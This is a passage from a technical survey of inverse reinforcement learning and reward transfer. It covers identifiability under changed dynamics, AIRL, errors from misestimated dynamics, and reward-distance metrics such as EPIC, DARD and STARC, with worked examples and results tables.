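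Fu, Luo and Levine therefore look for "disentangled" rewards, which produce the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their first theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state and that the environment's transitions meet a certain condition. If a learned reward also depends only on the state and explains the expert's behaviour in that environment, it equals the true reward plus a constant, so it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics.

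Two rewards that explain the same maximum causal entropy behaviour differ by γE[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s) for some function f. If both rewards depend only on the state, the expected value of f(s′) can't depend on the action. In a deterministic environment, f must then have the same value at every state the agent can reach in one step from s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of links connect all the states, f is constant, so the rewards differ only by a constant.

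The three-state example fails this condition, since A and B are linked through S but nothing links S to them. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 9 to the reward in S and subtract 10 in A and B without changing behaviour, because the agent must alternate between S and the other two states. In a new environment where the agent can stay in S, it would collect the extra 9 at every step. If the original environment also allowed staying in S, all three states would be linked and the problem would disappear.

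The second theorem, that a reward valid under all dynamics must depend only on the state, is too strong as stated. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a true reward that depends only on the state gives a reward that depends on the next state but is still valid under all dynamics, as Ng and colleagues proved. The published proof covers only learned rewards that depend on the state and action. For those, the conclusion is correct when the true reward depends only on the state, because the two rewards must differ by potential shaping, and only a constant potential is possible without access to the next state.

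### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The method that Fu, Luo and Levine built on these results is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier contains a function f(s, a, s′) that also serves as the learned reward. If nothing restricts f, ideal training makes it equal to the advantage of the expert's action, which depends heavily on the old dynamics. AIRL instead builds f from two parts:

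f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and meets the linking condition, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g recovers that reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The potential h absorbs the shaping, so the developer keeps only g for use under new dynamics.

The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where any action in one state earned a reward of 1. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and an agent trained on that reward under new dynamics did only slightly better than one acting at random.

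In the second test, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left. The researchers then moved the wall so that it had to go round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The methods with action-dependent rewards had learned to favour the old route, which was now blocked.

In the third test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, less than half the 315.5 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and an older adversarial method scored about −44 with either kind of reward.

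Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state lowered its score for a running "half-cheetah" from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on a benchmark where nothing changed between training and testing. A state-only reward can also fail entirely, as it does on the slippery grid, where an expert prefers going right in every state. Such a reward could explain this preference only if the value of a state kept rising towards the right, all the way round the grid and back to the start, which is impossible.

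The method in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns a reward that still depends on the action, along with a separate potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence its future. But behaviour in a single environment can't show whether the method has removed the right potential.

### When the linking condition is not enough

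The proof of AIRL's first theorem has a gap when the environment is random. The argument requires f to be equal at all the next states, but the proof shows only that the average of f is the same for every action. Suppose there are two states and every action leads to each with probability 0.5. The states are linked, but the agent's choices have no effect, so the expert acts at random whatever the reward is, and no method could learn the reward from this behaviour.

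*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other cases where the linking condition holds but AIRL does not recover the reward up to a constant. It instead requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and I is the identity matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this rank condition holds naturally when there are many states, under a prior that assumes no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

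The two-state example also meets this condition, because P − I has rank 1, so it isn't sufficient either. A condition on a single matrix can't show whether the agent's actions matter. Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards compares the actions' effects, so it rules out the two-state example. In deterministic environments, their condition is the same as the linking condition.

### Almost the right reward

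In their rank test for learning a reward from two environments, Rolland and colleagues assume that the observer knows the expert's policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly a learned reward can transfer when the observer has only demonstrations.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the expert acts at random. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly, say to 0.26. That difference is enough to pass the rank test. With γ = 0.9, the expert chooses this action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time. If the reward had the opposite sign, the expert would choose it about 50.2% of the time. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 for the gap between these frequencies to reach two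 standard errors.

Suppose the observer gets the sign wrong. In a third environment, one action in state 0 keeps the agent there, and the other moves it to state 1 for good. The agent should move, but the learned reward makes it stay most of the time. Starting in state 0, it achieves a value of about 5.9 instead of 15.5, including the entropy bonus. Averaged over both starting states, the loss is about 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1, but the figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

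Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. In each of the two environments, the reward changes that an observer can't detect form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, and the second principal angle θ₂ is the smallest angle between them once we set this shared direction aside. The rank test checks only whether θ₂ is above zero.

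Their main theorem concerns a learned reward under which both experts are nearly optimal, each falling short by at most ε. An agent that uses this reward in any other environment then loses at most

C ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

where C depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the experts' behaviour. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large. Geometrically, each environment confines the learned reward to a strip around the true one. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap only near the true reward, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap extends far away from it.

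The constant C can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, it includes the factors 2¹² and e²⁰, whose product alone is about 2 trillion. The theorem can therefore guide the choice of environments, but it gives no usable estimate of the loss in a case like this. According to the paper, the theorem describes a worst case, and better constants may be possible. The paper's experiments tested the prediction about angles on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, northwards for one expert and eastwards for the other. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward then worked better both with wind from a new direction and in a windless grid where the actions had different effects.

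A second theorem gives an upper bound on the loss when a reward learned from one expert is used in a similar environment. The bound depends on the error in fitting the expert and on D² sin²θ_max, where D is the largest possible distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that there is no guarantee however similar the dynamics are, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only bounded rewards on states and actions, which rules out redistribution, and they allow a small loss. Even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, their bound is zero only if the angle is zero.

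### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin and colleagues (2026), lets the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment expected to add the most information. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

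Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but none of the available environments reveal. Only a different collection of environments, not more demonstrations, can reduce this second part.

In one experiment, the learner had ten environments with 20 states and five actions, and received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In "evenly varied" collections, all pairs of environments differed strongly, while "unevenly varied" collections mixed similar and very different ones.

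| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycle first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycle through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the policy in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In this experiment, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied from the expert in that environment. Learned rewards transferred better than copied policies only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring rewards.

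Active choice did even better in a set of 100 random mazes, where it needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable cells have the same reward. The environments in these experiments were small, and the learner knew how random the expert's behavior was. The version that skipped the initial cycle performed best, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it.

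### Learning the reward and the new policy together

When demonstrations come from only one environment, the expert's behaviour leaves exactly one number per state undetermined in a reward on states and actions. A researcher can settle these numbers by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do this by fixing the average reward of a chosen policy in every state. In their medical example, they fix the reward for giving no treatment. If the assumed numbers are wrong, collecting more demonstrations won't correct them.

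Under this assumption, the remaining error comes from limited data. The obvious method estimates the reward from the old environment, then treats it as known when computing a policy for the new one, so any error in fitting the reward directly affects the new values. Hao and colleagues estimate the reward and compute the policy together, which cancels the main effect of that fitting error. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

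They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one. At the lowest of three levels of randomness in the new policy, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. The loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the error in the values had little effect on which actions the policy preferred. Their general bound on this loss shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many observations from both environments.

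## What goes wrong when the dynamics are misestimated?

Even if the environment stays the same, a reward can fail when the person who shapes or infers it has a wrong model T̂ of the real dynamics T. The harm depends on where T̂ enters the calculation.

### Shaping with a learned model

A designer who adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) after each real step needs no model of the dynamics, because s′ is the state the agent actually reached. The shaping terms telescope whatever the dynamics are. Shaping also does no extra damage if the agent trains entirely inside a wrong simulator. The resulting policy may be bad in the real environment, but it would be just as bad without shaping, because potential shaping also preserves the optimal policies under the simulator's dynamics, T̂.

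The trouble starts when a designer combines real steps with predictions from the model. Suppose they want a shaping reward that depends only on the state and action, perhaps to make the rewards less noisy. They replace Φ(s′) with its average under T̂, written E_T̂[Φ(s′)]. With the true average, this would be potential shaping plus a successor redistribution, so it would be safe. With the model's average, each action receives an extra reward of

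e(s, a) = γ(E_T̂[Φ(s′)] − E_T[Φ(s′)]).

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose there are two states, with potentials of 10 and 0. From either state, action a leads to the high-potential state with probability 0.5, but the model's estimate is 0.6. The expected potential of the next state is therefore 6 under the model and 5 under the true dynamics, which gives an error of 0.9 × (6 − 5) = 0.9 every time the agent takes a.

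Suppose action b has the same real probabilities as a, and the model estimates b's correctly. The two actions lead to the same future, so the agent should choose whichever has the higher original reward. If b's reward is 0.5 higher, the error of 0.9 makes a look better by 0.4. The agent then takes a at every step and loses 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. If b's reward is 1 higher, the error is too small to change the choice.

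In general, if e always lies between e_min and e_max, the agent can lose at most (e_max − e_min)/(1 − γ), because the error shifts the value of every policy by between e_min/(1 − γ) and e_max/(1 − γ). Here the limit is 9, and the loss comes close to it when the reward for b is just under 0.9 higher. An error that is the same on every step is harmless, but one that is the same only across the actions in a single state can cause a loss, since it gives the agent a reason to keep returning to that state.

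The error also scales with the potential, so doubling Φ doubles the error. With the sampled term, the size of Φ doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Bahrpeyma warns that shaping from a learned world model can reward the model's mistakes, and that exact policy invariance is lost unless the designer turns the prediction into a valid potential.

One option is to use the estimated model only to choose the potential Φ. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) trains robots in a simulator and uses the resulting value function, V_sim, as Φ. Training then continues on the real robot, with γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s) added to the reward for each real transition. Over an infinite horizon, this preserves the optimal policies however wrong the simulator is.

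They deliberately gave up part of that guarantee by optimising only H steps at a time. The sum then keeps the term γᴴV_sim(s_H), like the one Grześ found at the end of episodes, and this term pulls the robot towards states with high value in the simulator. Suppose V_sim overrates one final state by 10 relative to another. With γ = 0.9, an error of 5.9 remains when H is 5, but only 0.05 when H is 50.

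Learning is much easier with a short horizon, and Yin and colleagues expected that a simulator with poor contact physics would still put states in roughly the right order. For example, a hammer has to move towards the nail both in simulation and in reality. They tested the method on hammering, insertion and three pushing tasks. Policies taken straight from the simulator failed on all five. The method needed up to ten times fewer real samples than other ways of continuing the training, so in these tasks, at least, the benefit of the shorter horizon outweighed the harm from the bias.

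### Inferring a reward with the wrong model

Suppose an observer watches an expert in the real environment, assumes the dynamics are T̂, and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour under T̂.

Skalse and Abate proved that if T̂ differs from T at all, the learned reward can have different optimal policies from the true one, whatever dynamics we use to compare them. Their theorem applies to any model of behaviour that is invariant to successor redistribution, meaning that its predictions don't change when reward is moved between successor states without changing the expected reward. The usual models of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts all have this property.

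In that 2023 paper, they added that the optimal policies will "presumably" be similar if T̂ is close to T. Their later article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this isn't guaranteed either. On their scale from 0 (same policy ordering) to 1 (opposite orderings), the worst-case distance is at least 0.5, however small the error in the dynamics. They consider distances above 0.5 so large that a guarantee at that level would be almost useless.

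The number 0.5 comes from the distance between two rewards that fit the same behaviour. As with transfer, successor redistribution can make them almost exact opposites under T, at a distance close to 1, so the true reward can't be closer than 0.5 to both.

On the muddy road, for example, suppose an observer believes that going ahead works with probability 0.79, when the true probability is 0.8. The observer could redistribute reward between success and failure in a way that seems harmless but actually lowers the average reward for going ahead by 100. A rider trained on that reward would turn back at halfway.

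An observer cannot detect an error in the estimated dynamics T̂ from the expert's behaviour alone. Under any T̂, every policy that takes all actions with positive probability is the maximum causal entropy policy for some reward, so a wrong model fits the expert's choices as well as the right one does. To find the error, the observer has to compare the predicted transitions with the real ones.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for a wrong discount factor, with potential shaping taking the role of redistribution. They found these results more surprising than the one about dynamics, because researchers often choose γ rather arbitrarily and may have no way to tell which γ an expert used.

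### When the reward depends only on the state and action

The muddy-road example needs a reward that distinguishes success from failure. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate noted that their negative results might not hold for restricted classes of reward.

For such rewards we can calculate the error exactly. Take a maximum causal entropy expert with policy π and value function V (including the entropy bonus). An observer who knows π and V but uses the wrong dynamics in the formula of Cao and colleagues calculates

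R̂(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE_T̂[V(s′)].

The true reward R has E_T in place of E_T̂, so R̂ − R = γ(E_T − E_T̂)V. This is the shaping error from before, with Φ = −V. Suppose γ = 0.9 and V is 10 in one next state and 0 in the other. If the model's probability is wrong by 0.1, the reward is wrong by 0.9, and if the probability is wrong by 0.01, the reward is wrong by 0.09. The reward error is proportional to the model's error, and so is the bound on the agent's loss.

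In practice, the observer doesn't know V and may use some other function v, because each choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour under T̂. Replacing V with v in the formula for R̂ gives

R̂ = R + (potential shaping, averaged under T) + γ(E_T − E_T̂)v.

The shaping is harmless in the real environment, so the damage depends on the values the observer assumes, not on the expert's actual values. The table shows the error for one action when the model's probability is wrong by 0.01:

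| Assumed values of the two next states | Error in the reward |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 and 0 | 90 |

In the first row, the learned reward is (1/β) log π, which involves no model. It ranks all policies correctly in the real environment even if T̂ is badly wrong. It has little use in environments with different dynamics, because a maximum causal entropy agent trained on it would copy the expert's policy under any dynamics.

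The last row shows how the negative theorems and the error formula can both be true. The theorems cover every reward that fits the behaviour, including rewards with enormous values, which turn a tiny mistake in the model into a large one in the reward. Making rewards depend only on states and actions does not prevent this by itself, so the observer must also limit the rewards' size, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did for their bound on similar environments.

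The error formula limits the agent's loss, while the distance can be 1 even when very little reward is at stake. For small errors and an agent that also values entropy, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the loss shrinks even faster, with the square of the mismatch between the expert's reward and the assumed one.

Some mistakes in the model do no harm to state–action rewards of any size. In the example of the three lakes where a pilot steers east or west, lake B differs from lake A only by a steady wind. An observer who mistakes lake A for lake B makes the same error on every step, so the learned reward is off by a constant. Steering has a stronger effect in lake C. If the observer mistakes lake A for lake C and assumes the east shore is worth 10 more than the west, the error is −2.7 for steering east and 0.9 for steering west, so the learned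 reward favours west by 3.6 too much. The harm here depends on whether the model is wrong about the difference that the agent's choice makes.

### Estimating the dynamics from samples

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, proved a similar formula for optimal experts. Such an expert reveals less, so they study the whole set of rewards on states and actions under which the expert's policy is optimal. Each reward in this set has the form

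r(s, a) = V(s) − γE_T[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others.

Suppose the observer estimates both the dynamics and the policy. For every true member r of this set with rewards no larger than R_max, the estimated set contains some r̂ that differs from it by at most

ζ(s, a) · [the expert never takes a in s, but the estimate has them taking it] + γ|(E_T − E_T̂)V|.

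The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a deterministic expert, the term containing the bracket is zero once the observer has seen the expert act in every state. The remainder is the same as the earlier error formula. Because rewards are bounded by R_max, |V| is at most R_max/(1 − γ), which also bounds the error.

The theorem guarantees that a nearby reward exists. It also works in reverse, so every bounded reward in the estimated set is close to one that explains the expert's behavior. That reward may not be the expert's own, since a reward of zero everywhere always explains the expert's behavior. For use in a second environment, Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every reward that explains the expert's behavior in the first environment also explains what the expert would do in the second. This assumption rules out the main danger of deliberate transfer, and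 it holds automatically when the two environments are the same.

They then ask how many samples the observer needs if they can try any action in any state. For an error of at most ε in the optimal action values, sampling everything equally often takes a number of samples that grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

γ²R_max²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²),

where γ′ is the discount factor in the second environment. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. Raising both discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about 12,000 times as many. The formula gives an upper bound, and they leave open whether it is the best possible.

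Their algorithm TRAVEL needs fewer samples because it concentrates them on the states and actions that matter most to nearly optimal policies. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that equal sampling needed, although equal sampling seemed to do better at first. They also ran TRAVEL on 200 random environments with four ways of picking a reward from the estimated set. When the reward was picked at random, the error fell with more data but was hard to bring near zero, while the three methods with a definite criterion converged faster. The choice of reward from the set therefore affected performance even though all the rewards came from the same estimated model.

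*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the bound to several agents acting at once. The observer then needs the transition probabilities for each combination of actions, and three agents with five actions each have 125 combinations in every state. The paper states the model term as γ Σ|V(s′)(T − T̂)|, with the absolute value inside the sum, which can make the bound much looser. If two next states have values of 110 and 100, their probabilities are each wrong by 0.1, and γ is 0.9, the actual error is 0.9, but this term gives 18.9.

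*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't see the state directly and infers a reward from people's preferences between behaviours. The learner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation with an imperfect model of the dynamics. The resulting error in the reward has a statistical part that shrinks with more data, a part due to regularisation, and a bias from the wrong beliefs. More preference data does not remove this bias, but data that improves the model can reduce it.

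A single update can have a large error after a rare observation, because the calculation divides the model's error by the probability of that observation. But the average weights each update's error by the same probability, which cancels the division, so the expected error of an update stays proportional to the error in the model.

### When the expert had different dynamics

Sometimes a learner models its own environment accurately but wrongly assumes that the expert's environment had the same dynamics. A self-driving car, for example, may learn from demonstrations on a car with different brakes. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that sees only how often an optimal expert visits each state, with later visits counting less. The learner looks for the most random policy that would match these frequencies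 under its own dynamics, along with a reward that explains the policy. The true reward depends only on the state.

They compare this learner with one whose demonstrations come from its own environment. The difference in true value between the two learned policies is at most

γ|R|_max d/(1 − γ)²,

where |R|_max is the size of the largest reward. To get d, add up the differences between the two sets of outcome probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.

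Their example has a start state and two states that the agent can never leave, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward −1. Action a leads to the good state and action b to the bad one. In the expert's environment, a instead leads to the bad state with some probability, say 0.1. In the learner's environment, it never does. The expert always takes a and ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. To match these frequencies, the learner takes b 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it achieves a value of 7.2 instead of the 9 it would get by always taking a.

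Viano and colleagues cite this example as evidence that their bound is tight. It shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but d is 0.2 here, so the bound allows a loss of 18. That is ten times the actual loss and as much as the learner would lose by always taking b. The reward that the learner recovers still ranks the good state above the bad one, so an agent that simply maximised it would do better than the learner's policy, always taking a and losing nothing.

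If the failures happen in the learner's environment instead, the expert always reaches the good state, and no learner policy can match that. Viano and colleagues give a rank test for whether a matching policy exists. A learner that matches state frequencies can therefore sometimes discover that its assumption is wrong, unlike an observer who works from the expert's choices.

The proposed remedy is to train against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst move. In the example, the opponent has control 10% of the time and always chooses b. This accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy has to choose a every time. Without the opponent, that policy achieves the full value of 9.

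The experiments used five small grid environments. The expert's next state was random with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and the learner's with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method continued to perform almost as well as an agent that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, because it guarded against failures that never happened.

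The main comparison used the best of several opponent strengths for the robust method. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a user would have to choose the strength in advance. An opponent that is too strong reduces performance slightly, but if it is too weak, the loss still grows with the mismatch, as in the standard method. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's probability of control to about d/2, calculated from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

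## Should a measure of distance between rewards depend on the dynamics?

Developers who learn a reward function often want to check it against a reference, such as the true reward in a benchmark. Comparing the two number by number doesn't work, because a reward and 100 times that reward can differ hugely on every step and still lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 also gives two almost equal rewards that lead to opposite behaviour.

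The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and score the agent with the reference reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that this tests the learned reward in only one environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

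A distance between reward functions lets us compare them without training a policy, but it has to ignore differences that don't change which policies are optimal. These are potential shaping, positive scaling and, if the dynamics are known, successor redistribution, which leaves each action's average reward in each state unchanged.

### Removing shaping without the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores only shaping and scaling, so it doesn't need the dynamics. The first step replaces each reward function with a canonical version:

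C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

Here M(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, whether or not the dynamics allow that transition. M̄ is the average of M over random states.

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers M(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant that is the same across states. The term −M(s) therefore adds Φ(s) back, γM(s′) subtracts γΦ(s′), and the last term removes the remaining constant. In the small example with states s, m and z, a potential of 10 at m and γ = 0.9, the step from s to m has a shaping reward of 9. The average shaping reward for a random jump is −7 from m, 3 from either of the other states, and −1/3 overall. The canonical value of the shaping reward for the step from s to m is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 7 − 3 + 0.9/3 = 0.

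The second step samples transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for R_B instead of R_A, it loses at most

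16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

in return under R_A. D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K is large if the coverage distribution neglects steps that the optimal agents take. With uniform coverage, K = |S|²|A| is enough under any dynamics, so the guarantee extends to environments nobody has seen. It is a loose guarantee, though. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ‖R_A‖D is 64,000.

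### Predicting performance in a new maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze that Fu, Luo and Levine used for AIRL. They learned rewards in one maze, measured each reward's distance from the true reward there, and trained new agents on each reward in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows EPIC distances for two coverage distributions, one from random actions and one that mixes random and expert behaviour. Returns are averages over nine training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

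| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

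Among the four learned rewards, EPIC clearly separates the two that work from the two that don't, in both mazes. It doesn't reliably rank the two that work, since the preference-based reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is but did better in the new maze. The AIRL results also show that the usual test can miss a bad reward. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed there.

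Mirage is a reward function designed to make the EPIC distance fail. It equals the true reward except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. Random actions rarely reach the false goal, so EPIC with random coverage rates Mirage as closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Mixed coverage reveals the difference. EPIC's formula doesn't include the dynamics, but someone still has to choose which transitions matter.

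### Rewards for impossible transitions

To calculate M(s), EPIC uses rewards for jumps between arbitrary states. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object that learned rewards are unreliable on such jumps (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022). For example, data from a home robot contains no cases of the robot teleporting across a room, so a model trained on that data assigns teleporting an arbitrary reward.

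Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces most of the random jumps with steps that the environment allows:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state it leads to from s, and S″ is a state it leads to from s′. Shaping still cancels, because the last term removes the potentials of S′ and S″ that the other two leave. The step from S′ to S″ may be impossible, but both states are at least close to s and s′. DARD then uses the same correlation as EPIC.

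Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures on Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One hand-made reward was a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use a coverage distribution generated by random actions.

| Environment and reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
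|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although the preference reward produced a far worse policy. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distances differ much less than the returns do. A further test supports the diagnosis. When the researchers also trained the Bouncing Balls regression model on random pairs of states, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014. However, they had deliberately given the models in that environment an input that makes impossible jumps a problem.

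DARD works poorly where all nearby steps have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward can be larger than the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues also give no bound on the loss from using a reward that is a small DARD distance from the true one.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics to remove successor redistribution as well as shaping. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with three steps:

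1. Canonicalise. Pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and replace the reward with the advantage Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which neither shaping nor redistribution affects.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, for instance the square root of the sum of its squares. This removes positive scaling. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for instance as the length of their difference.

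The distance in Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems is a STARC metric. Unlike EPIC and DARD, every STARC metric comes with bounds in both directions for the given dynamics. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of π under R₁, and range₁ for the gap between the best and worst possible J₁. Suppose someone switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

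For every pair of rewards, some such switch loses at least L · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the metric, but not on the rewards.

The upper bound holds because, after the first two steps, the two rewards can disagree about any policy's return by at most a constant times d. Switching to a policy with a higher return under R₂ can therefore lower the return under R₁ by at most twice that amount. The lower bound holds because returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and these frequencies fill a solid region. If the two rewards increase in different directions, the return under R₂ stays constant along some line through the region while the return under R₁ changes, and it changes more the larger the angle between those directions.

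A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Any other distance with both bounds differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

### The same pair in two environments

Consider two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9. Both rewards are zero except when the agent takes action a in state 1:

| Action a in state 1 leads to | R₁ | R₂ |
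|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 3 | −1 |
| state 2 | −1 | 3 |

In the first environment, every action leads to each state with probability 0.5. Taking a in state 1 then earns an average reward of 1 under both R₁ and R₂, so they rank all policies the same way. In the second environment, every action leads to state 2. Taking a in state 1 then earns −1 under R₁ and 3 under R₂, so they rank policies in opposite orders.

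In the second environment, if the policy π used by STARC acts at random, state 1 has a value of −0.5 under R₁ and 1.5 under R₂, and state 2 has a value of 0. In state 1, canonicalising gives −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b under R₁, and 1.5 for a and −1.5 for b under R₂. After normalising, each reward is the negative of the other. The table gives all three distances, with STARC halved so that it also runs from 0 to 1. Each method gives equal weight to all the transitions it samples, which for DARD are only the possible ones.

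| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DARD | 0.93 | 1 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 |

EPIC gives almost the largest possible distance in the first environment, where choosing the wrong reward does no harm. STARC gives a distance of zero there, but that result doesn't carry over to the second environment, where optimizing R₂ produces the worst possible policy under R₁. DARD uses the dynamics but doesn't remove redistribution, so it also overstates the distance in the first environment.

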